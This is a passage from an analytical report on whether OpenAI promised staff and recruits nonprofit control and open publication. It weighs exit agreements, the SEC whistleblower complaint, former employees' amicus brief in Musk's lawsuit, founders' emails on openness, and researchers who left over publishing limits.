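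OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they now worked, and that "we don't expect that to change". People worried about retaliation wanted an assurance, but the spokesperson only described past practice and predicted it would continue. Former staff qualified for the SoftBank sale that December, though this alone doesn't show that OpenAI treated its critics like everyone else.

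### What recruits knew about the conditions

The paperwork that recruits signed when they joined included the 60-day condition, which required departing employees to sign a "general release" or lose their units, including vested ones. A general release is usually a waiver of legal claims, so even a careful reader might have expected to give up the right to sue over unpaid wages, but not the right to criticise the company. The document OpenAI gave departing employees also covered confidentiality and disparagement.

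Few people seem to have noticed the line. A former employee who later worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that it had "never occurred" to them that OpenAI could take back equity or block its sale. They had signed the exit agreement assuming it couldn't possibly forbid true and reasonable criticism. Silicon Valley employees generally regard vested equity as theirs, much like salary already paid.

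There is no public evidence that recruiters either explained the condition or denied that it existed. The fairest charge is therefore that OpenAI gave recruits poor notice of what they were accepting. The usual complaint about recruiting is the opposite, that a lab says more than it puts in writing. If a company used a whole-agreement clause to exclude its spoken assurances, it would also be holding recruits to written conditions that nobody had mentioned.

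The threat to equity applied only to some cohorts. Someone who worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was only a nonprofit, recalled in a post having an exit agreement but no equity to lose. The post dates lifelong non-disparagement terms to at least that year, before OpenAI created the capped-profit company. The equity units later gave OpenAI a much stronger way to get people to accept those terms.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

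In July 2024, it became public that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's employee agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US investment markets regulator. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations. The non-disparagement clauses allegedly had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Employees allegedly needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, had to keep agreements secret even if they were unlawful, and had to waive the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers. The whistleblowers' lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement and to fine the company for each improper one.

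The law firm said OpenAI's employment agreements contained these clauses. If so, the restrictions may have applied to people while they worked there as well as after they left. But these were allegations by lawyers for unnamed clients, and the SEC would not comment on whether it had received a submission, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024). On 1 August, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed it.

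### Anthropic's agreements

The affair prompted questions about other labs. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity.

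McCandlish also wrote that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about this. He later added that he was not claiming Anthropic had never offered a confidential agreement. He said the company would not enforce the terms against people raising safety concerns, but would continue to honour mutual agreements. His admission deserves more weight because it embarrassed a company that presents itself as unusually careful. His claim about equity favours Anthropic, so it needs other evidence.

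Even less is known about Google DeepMind's contracts. One former OpenAI employee mentioned having a "more normal and time-bounded" clause with Alphabet against recruiting its staff, but this is little evidence of what DeepMind promises its researchers.

### Control, openness and safety in the documents

Nonprofit control has the best written support of the three. Someone who joined OpenAI in the spring of 2019 would have signed papers stating that the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI still proposed in December 2024 to separate the nonprofit from the business, a plan Not For Private Gain later compared with the final outcome. The current commitment is in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the new company's directors for as long as it holds a special class of stock, and the nonprofit's board decides whether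 to give up that stock. OpenAI's employees are not parties to the memorandum.

No known employee document commits OpenAI to publishing research, and in the Charter, which staff agreed to put first, OpenAI predicted that it would publish less. So a 2019 recruit who expected to publish freely must have got that idea from conversations or from OpenAI's earlier statements.

The paperwork covers safety mainly through the Charter. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. That commitment is fairly specific, but it concerns an extreme situation and would not help a researcher who wanted to know how much computing power her safety team would get or whether anyone could delay a product launch. The 2025 memorandum requires the new company to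 publish the Charter, but that requirement alone does not oblige the company to put the Charter ahead of its shareholders' financial interests.

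## Whether OpenAI staff were promised nonprofit control

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to accept an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. At the time, OpenAI was still planning to take its business out of the nonprofit board's control. The twelve wrote that leaders and recruiters had presented this control as essential to the mission, and that people had joined because of it. The judge refused the brief three weeks later. The brief is still probably the fullest account employees have given of what OpenAI told them about the nonprofit.

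### The twelve and their account

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the request for Daniel Kokotajlo, Todor Markov, Rosemary Campbell, Jacob Hilton, Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger, William Saunders, Richard Ngo, Jeffrey Wu, Neil Chowdhury, Carroll Wainwright and Girish Sastry. Most had held jobs in AI policy, safety or alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). They had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform into for-profit*.

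Given those dates, none of the twelve heard the 2016 or 2017 pitch as a new recruit. Because of their jobs, and because they alleged that OpenAI used its structure particularly to recruit people concerned about AI safety, their testimony is good evidence of what it told safety and policy staff but poor evidence of what it told everybody.

The most clearly dated claim is about a company-wide meeting in late 2020. The brief's signers recalled Altman stressing how important the nonprofit's governance and oversight were for putting safety and broad social benefit ahead of short-term financial gains. His exact word is uncertain, since All Global News' unsigned article *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition* has "paramount" and Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) has "critical". Both articles report on the brief,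 so they are not independent sources for the meeting.

The signers also said, as quoted by All Global News, that "it was common to cite OpenAI's unique governance structure" to candidates as a reason to prefer it to "competitors such as Google or Anthropic". Anthropic did not exist until 2021, after OpenAI had created its capped-profit company, so recruiters who made that comparison were advertising a business under a nonprofit's control rather than a nonprofit with no business.

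Some people turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI's work ethical, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them and betrayed the nonprofit*. The former employees also said that OpenAI reassured its staff in 2019, when it created the capped-profit company, and that it had consistently presented the Charter to staff as binding.

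The signers cared about the board's authority because of a commitment in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. They argued that if shareholders controlled the business, they would want it to race ahead, and OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to stopping. For a safety researcher, the nonprofit's control made the rest of the Charter believable. The signers wrote that giving up that control would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments.

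Fortune reported that five of the twelve also signed an open letter against the restructuring later that month, along with four other former employees. The letter is a legal argument based mostly on public statements. It shows that more former staff objected to the plan, but adds little evidence about what anyone was told when they were hired.

### Todor Markov's declaration

The filing included a three-page declaration by Markov, a researcher who had since moved to Anthropic. He went much further than the brief, alleging that OpenAI had used its Charter to deceive its staff.

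Markov had direct knowledge of a narrower subject. According to Futurism, in 2024 he discovered the clause that stopped departing employees from criticising the company. Altman told staff that he had not known about the threat to their equity, and documents he had signed then became public. The documents and Altman's denial are both on record, so this evidence does not depend on Markov's memory.

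The rest of the declaration is inference. Markov concluded from the signature that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees". That is a reasonable suspicion, though the signature alone doesn't prove it. Markov then inferred that a chief executive who lied about exit agreements was probably lying about other important matters, including his commitment to the Charter. He concluded that the Charter had been "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", and had placed no real check on OpenAI's growth. He took OpenAI's later restructuring plan as further evidence that the Charter and mission had been a facade "all along".

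Each step needs more support than the one before. People who lie to escape embarrassment do not necessarily lie about their main purpose. Federal court rules also generally bar one side from using a lie on one occasion to show that someone lied on another, although they allow such evidence for narrower purposes, such as proving intent.

"All along" is the hardest part to establish. OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, but Markov's evidence concerns documents from 2023 and a denial from 2024. The same evidence could exist if leaders believed in the Charter in 2018 and abandoned it later, as the cost of building AI rose. The Charter could also have attracted idealists without being a trick, because a company that sincerely holds a principle will still mention it to candidates who share it.

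Records from 2017 are more useful for judging the founders' sincerity. OpenAI has published notes of a September 2017 call in which Musk told his co-founders Brockman and Ilya Sutskever that they had to work out how to "transition from non-profit" to something that was still "essentially philanthropic". Sutskever raised the option of keeping the nonprofit and adding an ordinary company. Brockman's private notes from that year also show that he was uneasy about professing commitment to the nonprofit while a for-profit company was under discussion. Recruits saw none of this, so the notes are not evidence of what staff heard.

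The 2017 records suggest that the founders regarded the nonprofit form as negotiable before they wrote the Charter. That makes it harder to believe they were firmly committed to it, but does not show they were insincere about the mission.

### Why the judge refused the brief

Gonzalez Rogers addressed the request in a footnote to her ruling of 1 May 2025, writing that the brief made "factual assertions" and did not help her to understand the legal questions (Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*).

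The judge's reason for refusing the brief depended on the stage the case had reached. OpenAI and Microsoft had filed motions to dismiss, in which defendants argue that a claim would fail even if every fact the plaintiff alleges were true, as Piedmont Exedra's *Judge’s ruling gives Musk green light to press forward with his fraud* explains. She therefore had to assume Musk's allegations were true and decide whether the law offered him a remedy. Factual accounts from twelve more people could not help her decide that. She would have had the same reason to refuse the brief even if she had believed it, so her decision was not a finding that the signers were wrong.

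Eugene Volokh, a law professor who served as local counsel on the brief, made a similar point about the whole ruling in Reason (2025). The court considered only whether Musk had plausibly alleged something he could sue over, and did not decide whether OpenAI had actually broken a contract or committed fraud.

The judge had accepted an outside brief at an earlier stage, from Encode, an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring. OpenAI had not consented to that one either, according to Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024), which quotes one of her past decisions on the "broad discretion" judges have over such briefs. Encode mostly argued about the public interest, which the judge had to consider because Musk was then asking for an emergency order. The former employees mostly described meetings and conversations, at a stage when she was not weighing evidence.

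An employee can still testify about what they remember an executive saying, but one of the parties has to call them as a witness, as happened with Rosie Campbell at the 2026 trial, or attach their declaration to a motion that is decided on evidence. The employee must have heard the words personally. A lawyer could then ask who else was in the room, what came before the remark and whether anyone took notes.

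The rule against hearsay would probably not keep Altman's remarks out of evidence. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that one side offers as proof of what it says. Federal rules exempt an opposing party's own statements, and Altman was a defendant. They also exempt statements by a company's employees about matters within their jobs, which should cover a recruiter telling a candidate about the company. A lawyer trying to prove a promise also mainly needs to show that someone said the words, not that they were true.

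It would be harder to prove why colleagues joined. If a signer testified that a friend had turned down Google because of the nonprofit, OpenAI could object that the friend should testify instead. It could also question the relevance, since Musk, a donor, had to prove what OpenAI promised him. The twelve signers' account did not fit his lawsuit well. No employee has brought a public case about nonprofit control.

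### Did OpenAI say these things?

The complaint behind the brief has four steps:

1. OpenAI's leaders and recruiters told staff that the nonprofit was in control and that this was important.
2. In doing so, they assured staff that the nonprofit would stay in control.
3. People took jobs at OpenAI, or stayed in them, because of that assurance.
4. The restructuring broke it.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that OpenAI told staff about the importance of nonprofit control, because Altman said much the same in public for years. The open letter Not For Private Gain (2025) collects many of his statements. In a May 2015 email, before OpenAI existed, he proposed a project structured "so that the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". In the same email he predicted that it could attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field, who would receive "startup-like compensation"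 if it worked.

In a March 2017 interview, Altman said OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." He gave the US Senate a similar account of OpenAI's later structure in May 2023. According to The Decoder, he said that the nonprofit controlled the business, that investors and employees could earn only capped profits, and that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors." He also presented the structure as a way to keep OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. It would be strange if he had told interviewers and senators this but never mentioned it to his own staff.

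The journalist Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in February 2020 that OpenAI tied employees' pay partly to how well they had absorbed the Charter. She was writing years before Musk sued, so his lawsuit can't have influenced what her sources told her. Her report supports the signers' claim that OpenAI took the Charter seriously. It is weaker evidence that staff were promised nonprofit control, because the Charter doesn't mention a nonprofit board or promise anything about who would control the company.

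OpenAI did not dispute the signers' memories when reporters asked for comment. A spokesperson replied, "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere and our mission will remain the same", and pointed out that Anthropic, where some of the signers now worked, was also a public benefit corporation. The lack of a denial is only weak evidence that the memories are accurate, since companies rarely argue about a five-year-old meeting in a press statement.

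The signers' account of what recruiters told candidates is less certain than their account of Altman's general views. They say "it was common to cite" OpenAI's structure but identify no recruiter, candidate or date, details a California court would want before it let a fraud claim proceed. The twelve also signed a single document that lawyers had helped prepare, which is much weaker evidence than twelve separate written accounts of the same memory. Some of them may never have attended the 2020 meeting. Even so, their basic claim is modest. OpenAI was competing for people who worried about commercial pressure, and its chief executive publicly praised its unusual structure, so its recruiters had good reason to mention it.

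### A description or an assurance?

Most of the known statements describe OpenAI as it was at the time or explain why its structure was good. Few commit OpenAI to keeping that structure.

| Statement | Occasion | What kind of statement it was |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI doesn't "ever want" to make decisions to benefit shareholders | Altman's interview, March 2017 | A statement of aims, though a strong one |
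| The nonprofit keeps control of the new company | Announcement and staff paperwork, March 2019 | Close to an assurance, but OpenAI reserved the right to change its structure |
| Nonprofit oversight is "paramount" or "critical" | All-hands meeting, late 2020, from memory | A judgement about importance |
| OpenAI's governance sets it apart from Google and Anthropic | Recruiting conversations, some in 2021 or later, from memory | A description of the present, used as a selling point |
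| The nonprofit controls the business for humanity's benefit | Altman's Senate testimony, May 2023 | A description of the present |

The signers could reply that sorting the sentences this way ignores what a sensible listener would take them to mean. If a chief executive tells the whole company that nonprofit oversight is paramount for putting safety ahead of money, he implies that he won't try to remove that oversight when money becomes tempting. The arrangement is useful only if it lasts until OpenAI comes close to building AGI. A candidate told that the nonprofit is a "critical" difference between OpenAI and Google has little reason to care about that difference if it might be gone in four years.

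This is a good argument, and it is strongest for the reassurance given in 2019. Staff had just learned that their nonprofit was creating a company with investors, and the obvious worry was that investors would end up in charge. Telling staff that the nonprofit would keep control therefore answered a question about the future. However, the 2019 announcement also left OpenAI free to change that structure, which weakens the signers' argument.

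The argument is weaker for people who joined later. A recruit in 2021 could see that OpenAI had been a pure nonprofit for just over three years before it changed its structure. A recruit who cared about this had good reason to ask whether the structure might change again, and an answer from someone in authority would be much better evidence than general praise for the structure. None of the twelve has publicly described such an exchange.

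The speakers' authority was limited too. Altman could speak for himself but not for the board, and a researcher interviewing a candidate could not speak for Altman or the board. Any of the twelve who interviewed candidates would be first-hand witnesses to the pitch, but they would have been repeating what they had heard from others.

Gonzalez Rogers's ruling offers the signers some indirect support. She held that the statements Musk relied on were "actionable non-puffery", meaning they were definite enough to support a fraud claim. But she was assuming his allegations were true, and he alleged that OpenAI had obtained his money by promising to *maintain* its nonprofit status. She had earlier called it a "toss-up" whether OpenAI had made legally binding promises. In January 2026, when she sent the charitable-trust claim to a jury, she still considered the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg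 Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Employees who have only their memories of a meeting would be in a weaker position than Musk, who had years of emails with the founders.

The judge dismissed Musk's false-advertising claim partly because he had helped write OpenAI's founding announcement of December 2015, which described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". He could hardly say that it had misled him. An ordinary recruit who read the announcement on OpenAI's website might do better in this respect, having had no part in writing it.

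### Reliance and the November 2023 letter

Turning down another job is about the best evidence of reliance a recruit can offer. The signers reported that some people had done so, but no public account of the brief gives the number of people, the pay they turned down or the dates of their decisions. OpenAI also offered talented colleagues, large computers and equity that might become very valuable. Someone who chose it over Google in 2021 probably had several reasons, and may not know whether she would have gone to Google if OpenAI had been an ordinary company.

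A recruit choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic could more plausibly have relied on OpenAI's nonprofit control. Both companies hired people who worried about AI safety and offered a chance to work on advanced models, so the difference in governance could have decided the choice.

Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI before resigning in 2024 and was not one of the twelve, was also disappointed by the restructuring plan. In a comment quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that it was "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI" and that the nonprofit needed to uphold the mission. He was describing what he expected when he joined, but he did not identify anyone who had told him to expect it. People can form such a belief from the Charter, OpenAI's reputation or the word "nonprofit" alone.

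The main evidence that staff did not rely on a promise of nonprofit control comes from November 2023, when the nonprofit's board used its power to fire Altman. About 90 percent of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. He was back within days, after what Fortune (2025) called "a mass employee revolt". If nonprofit control had been a condition of working at OpenAI for most of these people, they probably would not have threatened to leave for an ordinary company that answers to its shareholders.

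The letter shows that most staff were willing to give up this board's control, at least under pressure. It is weaker evidence that they did not care about nonprofit control in general. The signers asked for new independent directors, which would have left a nonprofit board in charge. They also accused the directors of lacking competence, and the directors had barely explained why they fired Altman. An employee could think this board had used its power badly and still want a nonprofit board to have the final say.

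Money and fear also make the letter hard to interpret. OpenAI was conducting a tender offer, and some employees stood to lose millions of dollars if the company collapsed. One former employee who signed later recalled that many colleagues had not really trusted Altman, but thought they had to sign or let the company die. OpenAI's lawyers have rejected the suggestion that staff supported him only for the money. Fortune (2023) wrote that week that each employee would have to ask whether they supported OpenAI's original mission or what Altman had called "a lot of people getting rich", but many may have thought that saving the company served both.

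The letter also represents a different group from the brief. Most OpenAI employees in late 2023 were not safety researchers, and many had joined after ChatGPT made the company famous. Their actions under pressure that week are weak evidence of why a particular policy researcher accepted a job in 2019 or 2020, but they do make it hard to claim that OpenAI's staff as a whole had joined because of nonprofit control.

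### What the restructuring changed

The twelve objected to the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, under which a public benefit corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would keep shares and support charitable projects. They worried that the nonprofit would lose its power over the company, and under that plan it would have. OpenAI's reply that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" was accurate but did not answer this objection, because a nonprofit can survive, and become extremely rich, without controlling the company.

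OpenAI dropped the plan on 5 May 2025, four days after the judge refused the brief, following discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the structure it adopted that October, the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Whether OpenAI broke its word therefore depends on what it had assured people of:

- **That the nonprofit would keep control.** Formally, OpenAI kept this assurance, since a body that can appoint and dismiss all the directors has control in the ordinary corporate sense.
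- **That OpenAI's leaders would not try to end nonprofit control.** They broke this one in December 2024, even though they later gave up the attempt.
- **That the mission would always come before profit.** This is the most disputed case. The old operating agreement put the mission first, while directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance it against shareholders' interests. OpenAI agreed with the state regulators that on safety and security questions its directors would consider only the mission. On other questions, such as pricing or how fast to expand, shareholders' interests now count for more than they did.

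The signers seem to have cared most about the mission coming before profit, because they valued nonprofit control mainly as a way to stop shareholders from pushing OpenAI into a race. If so, the nonprofit's right to appoint directors preserves part of what they wanted. The nonprofit can replace directors who ignore the Charter, but it has to be willing to use that power. The last board that fired a chief executive lost most of its members within a week.

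The answer also depends on when someone joined. Someone who joined in 2018 because OpenAI was a nonprofit with no investors lost that in 2019, six years before the twelve filed their brief. By 2021, the capped-profit company already existed, so a recruiter could have promised a new hire at most that the nonprofit would keep controlling it, which it formally still does.

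## Whether researchers were promised open publication

OpenAI does not deny that it became less open about its research. The dispute is over what it meant by "open" in the first place, and a recruit could have taken the word in at least three ways:

- Researchers are free to publish papers about their work.
- The lab releases its code and trained models, so that outsiders can run them and build on them.
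- The lab shares the benefits of AI widely, for example through a free product, whatever it does with the research behind it.

A recruiter who says "we're open" can be right in one of these senses but not another. In its reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) pointed to the hundreds of millions of people who use the free version of its technology. That is a reasonable answer to someone who joined to spread the benefits of AI, but not to a scientist who joined expecting to publish. Publishing matters to scientists' careers because a researcher whose best work stays secret has little to show the next employer.

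### What OpenAI announced in 2015

When it launched on 11 December 2015, OpenAI announced that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code" (quoted in Fortune, 2015). It also said it would share any patents with the world. The statement on publishing doesn't cover trained models, and it has no time limit or exceptions. A recruit could fairly take it as an assurance that managers would help with papers, at least for the present, though "encouraged" falls short of a right to publish.

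*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that the founders wrote the announcement with recruits in mind. In November 2015, Brockman wanted the wording to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was "to attract top talent".

They had also discussed limits on openness. In June 2015 Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". On 20 November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The emails don't show whether OpenAI carried out either plan. If the contracts did mention the rule, the first researchers were told in writing about an exception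 that the public sentence left out.

Brockman was already sending out offers by then under the lab's working name, YC AI, which came from Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran. His standard email listed paid conference attendance as a benefit for staff who were presenting the lab's work or had been asked by the lab to attend. A candidate who read that would naturally expect to have something to present, though paying for travel is not the same as granting permission to publish. In the same email, Brockman told candidates to expect an agreement covering confidential information.

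### The January 2016 email

Three weeks after the launch, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, warned Musk that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might make the world more dangerous. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever replied the same day, 2 January 2016. Hassabis's signature appears in the thread reproduced by Internal Tech Emails.

Sutskever took the objection seriously. He argued that if AI improves very suddenly once it reaches a certain level, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build an unsafe one. He wrote that it would therefore "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that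 it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" to the message.

This is strong evidence of what Sutskever intended, because he was writing privately to colleagues, years before any lawsuit. Within a month of inviting researchers to come and publish, he expected OpenAI to publish less as its work became more important. He gave only one reason in that sentence for sharing in the meantime, which was recruitment. Musk agreed with him. Altman and Brockman were also recipients, but the published thread contains no reply from either, which is only weak evidence that they agreed.

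The email doesn't show that anyone planned to cheat recruits. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to share its research for some years, so a person who joined in early 2016 and hoped to publish soon would have got what the announcement offered, which would be hard to call promissory fraud. A recruit could better complain that OpenAI left out when it expected the sharing to end. That omission could matter a great deal to someone choosing where to spend a career, though it would hardly matter to someone planning to stay for two years.

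The emails don't record what interviewers told candidates. Brockman wrote on 21 February 2016 that OpenAI was making its first full-time offers since the founding, so it was recruiting within weeks of Sutskever's email. Interviewers might have explained the whole plan or repeated only what was in the announcement.

Some evidence suggests that the leaders would have been candid with anyone who asked. In March 2016 a fact checker for Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted an answer, which Musk approved, saying that giving away research was the best approach "in the short term" but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. In all cases, he wrote, OpenAI would give away the *benefits* of its research. This was close to what Sutskever had written in January, without the remark about recruitment. A candidate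 who asked Brockman the same question that spring would probably have got a similar answer, but one who had read "strongly encouraged to publish" had no obvious reason to ask.

OpenAI quoted the email in its 2024 reply to Musk, with a footnote to the original. In the main text, the quotation stops at "not share the science...", just before the remark about recruitment. The email works well as an answer to Musk, because he had read it and agreed with it, but researchers who joined that year had not seen it.

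### What each cohort could expect

In a paper about its mission, OpenAI continued to describe itself as publishing at top machine learning conferences and open-sourcing software tools. OpenAI had 60 full-time staff when it wrote the paper, and Sutskever had counted 55 staff in July 2017, so the paper probably dates from later that year.

"We don't encourage paper writing," Brockman wrote to Musk on 31 January 2018, "and so paper acceptance isn't a measure we optimize." This was nearly the opposite of the 2015 announcement. Brockman had a motive to play down papers, because Musk had just forwarded a chart showing Google far ahead with 83 submissions to a leading conference, and had told him that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure. The lab could also have been sharing its work through blog posts and code. Still, if Brockman was describing the lab accurately, researchers who joined in 2017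 to write papers had managers who did not much care whether they did.

OpenAI gave its first clear public warning a few months later. In its Charter of April 2018, it said it was publishing most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing and to make sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" more important. So OpenAI was telling safety, policy and standards researchers to expect more sharing of their work, and other researchers to expect less.

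The last change came in 2022. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the Oakland trial, the jury heard in closing arguments that OpenAI had publicly amended its certificate of incorporation that year to remove the open-source commitment because it didn't want to speed up its competitors.

| When someone joined | What OpenAI had told the public | What the recruit could fairly expect |
|---|---|---|
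| December 2015 to March 2018 | It would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers and code | To publish most work for the time being |
| April 2018 to 2021 | It published most research, but safety and security would reduce this | Growing limits on papers about building AI, and more sharing of safety and policy work |
| 2022 onwards | It had dropped open source from its certificate, while the Charter still stood | No release of code or models by default, but still a welcome for safety and policy papers |

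The sentence in OpenAI's Charter is a prediction, not a promise to publish less or to publish more on safety. But a machine learning researcher who joined in 2019 expecting to publish everything would need to show that someone had told her to disregard that prediction.

### Was openness a reason for joining?

Sutskever, who was well placed to know, thought that sharing research helped with recruitment. But the early staff whose reasons for joining are public mostly give other ones. Sutskever himself testified in May 2026 that he had declined a $6 million annual salary at Google to join OpenAI, and told the court that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman said that making AGI go well was the most important problem he could imagine working on.

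Both men founded a company that has since become less open, so they have a reason to remember the mission as what mattered. Sutskever put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. An email from launch day is more useful because it predates the dispute. In it, Altman told Musk that the new staff were shrugging off DeepMind's counteroffers, and quoted them as saying that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. He was passing on other people's remarks to a donor he wanted to please, but the phrase sounds more like a cause than a publication policy.

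Openness would also have done little to distinguish OpenAI from its rivals in 2016, because Google and Facebook were publishing heavily. Brockman recorded that Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered his colleague Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year, so Zaremba could not have chosen OpenAI over Facebook just so he could publish. More likely, researchers took the freedom to publish for granted, and a lab that refused it would have struggled to hire them. That would fit Sutskever's remark and explain why few people later named openness as their reason for joining.

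At the trial, most of the reported argument about openness concerned Musk. He testified that he had liked the name because "the 'open' in OpenAI represents open source", the journalist Adi Robertson reported from the courtroom. That is hard to reconcile with his "Yup" in January 2016. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors that there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The word "everything" makes that claim easy to defend, since the founders had planned exceptions from the beginning. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued in closing that OpenAI's leaders had failed to open-source their technology as its founding charter required (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). The jury decided the case on the deadline for suing and did not rule on that argument.

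Employees' reported testimony bears only indirectly on whether researchers were promised open publication. Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021, recalled that it was "very research-focused" at first and later became "more like a product-focused organization", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She was describing what people worked on and talked about, and a company focused on research may still publish very little.

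The twelve former employees who tried to file an amicus brief in 2025 do not seem to have relied on openness. MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025) says their case rested on the nonprofit's controlling role, the founding mission and the Charter's commitments, and The Decoder describes the same grounds. They were objecting to a change of control, so they had little reason to discuss papers. None of them joined before 2018, so most could have read the Charter's warning before joining.

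### Leaving OpenAI over limits on publishing

The people who have complained most publicly about publishing at OpenAI worked on the risks and effects of AI, and most of them did not want to reveal how to build the company's models.

Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications staff were gaining influence. Miles Brundage, who led the team studying whether the world was ready for AGI, left two months later. Fortune (2024) reported that he was one of several people at OpenAI who had faced problems over research they wanted to publish. OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its economists under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist.

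Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which drew on Wired's reporting. Wired's sources said that Cunningham had grown frustrated with limits on what the team could publish, and that at least one other economist had left in recent months. OpenAI was accused of playing down research on AI's economic harms.

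Neither Kokotajlo nor Cunningham is reported to have said that a recruiter assured him he could publish freely, so their accounts are evidence of how OpenAI treated research and only indirectly of what it had promised. But the 2018 Charter strengthens their case, because in it OpenAI predicted that sharing safety and policy research would become more important and gave safety and security as its reason for publishing less. A paper on how AI affects jobs doesn't help a rival build a model, and it is hard to see how it could endanger the public. An economist who read the Charter before joining could fairly have expected such work to be exempt from the general cutback in publishing. OpenAI could reply, correctly, that every company reviews research published under its name, and a sensible recruit would have expected some review.

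### Yann LeCun and Meta's laboratory

Meta, then called Facebook, hired the computer scientist Yann LeCun in 2013 to build its research laboratory, FAIR. He recalled in TNW's *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* that he was attracted by the opportunity and by "somewhat of a carte blanche to organize the lab" as he thought best. He immediately made open research central to the lab, and FAIR came to publish almost all of its work. Open publication was therefore part of the terms on which he joined, in that Facebook gave him the power to insist on it.

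Unlike most recruits, LeCun did not need Facebook to promise openness, because he could order it himself. The researchers he hired depended on him for it, and on Facebook leaving him in charge. They also had a public statement from the company. In a post about new hires and academic partnerships, Facebook (2018) described FAIR as a place "where researchers have the freedom to control their own agenda" and predicted that progress would come from collaboration and "openly publishing research". The post shows that Facebook expected its researchers to go on publishing, but it did not guarantee that they always could.

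By 2025 LeCun no longer had full freedom at FAIR. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* summarises a report by The Information, citing six people, that FAIR's papers needed stricter internal review before release. heise online's *FAIR* reported that some staff saw the extra review as encroaching on their freedom. LeCun considered stepping down that September, partly because Meta had named someone else chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory.

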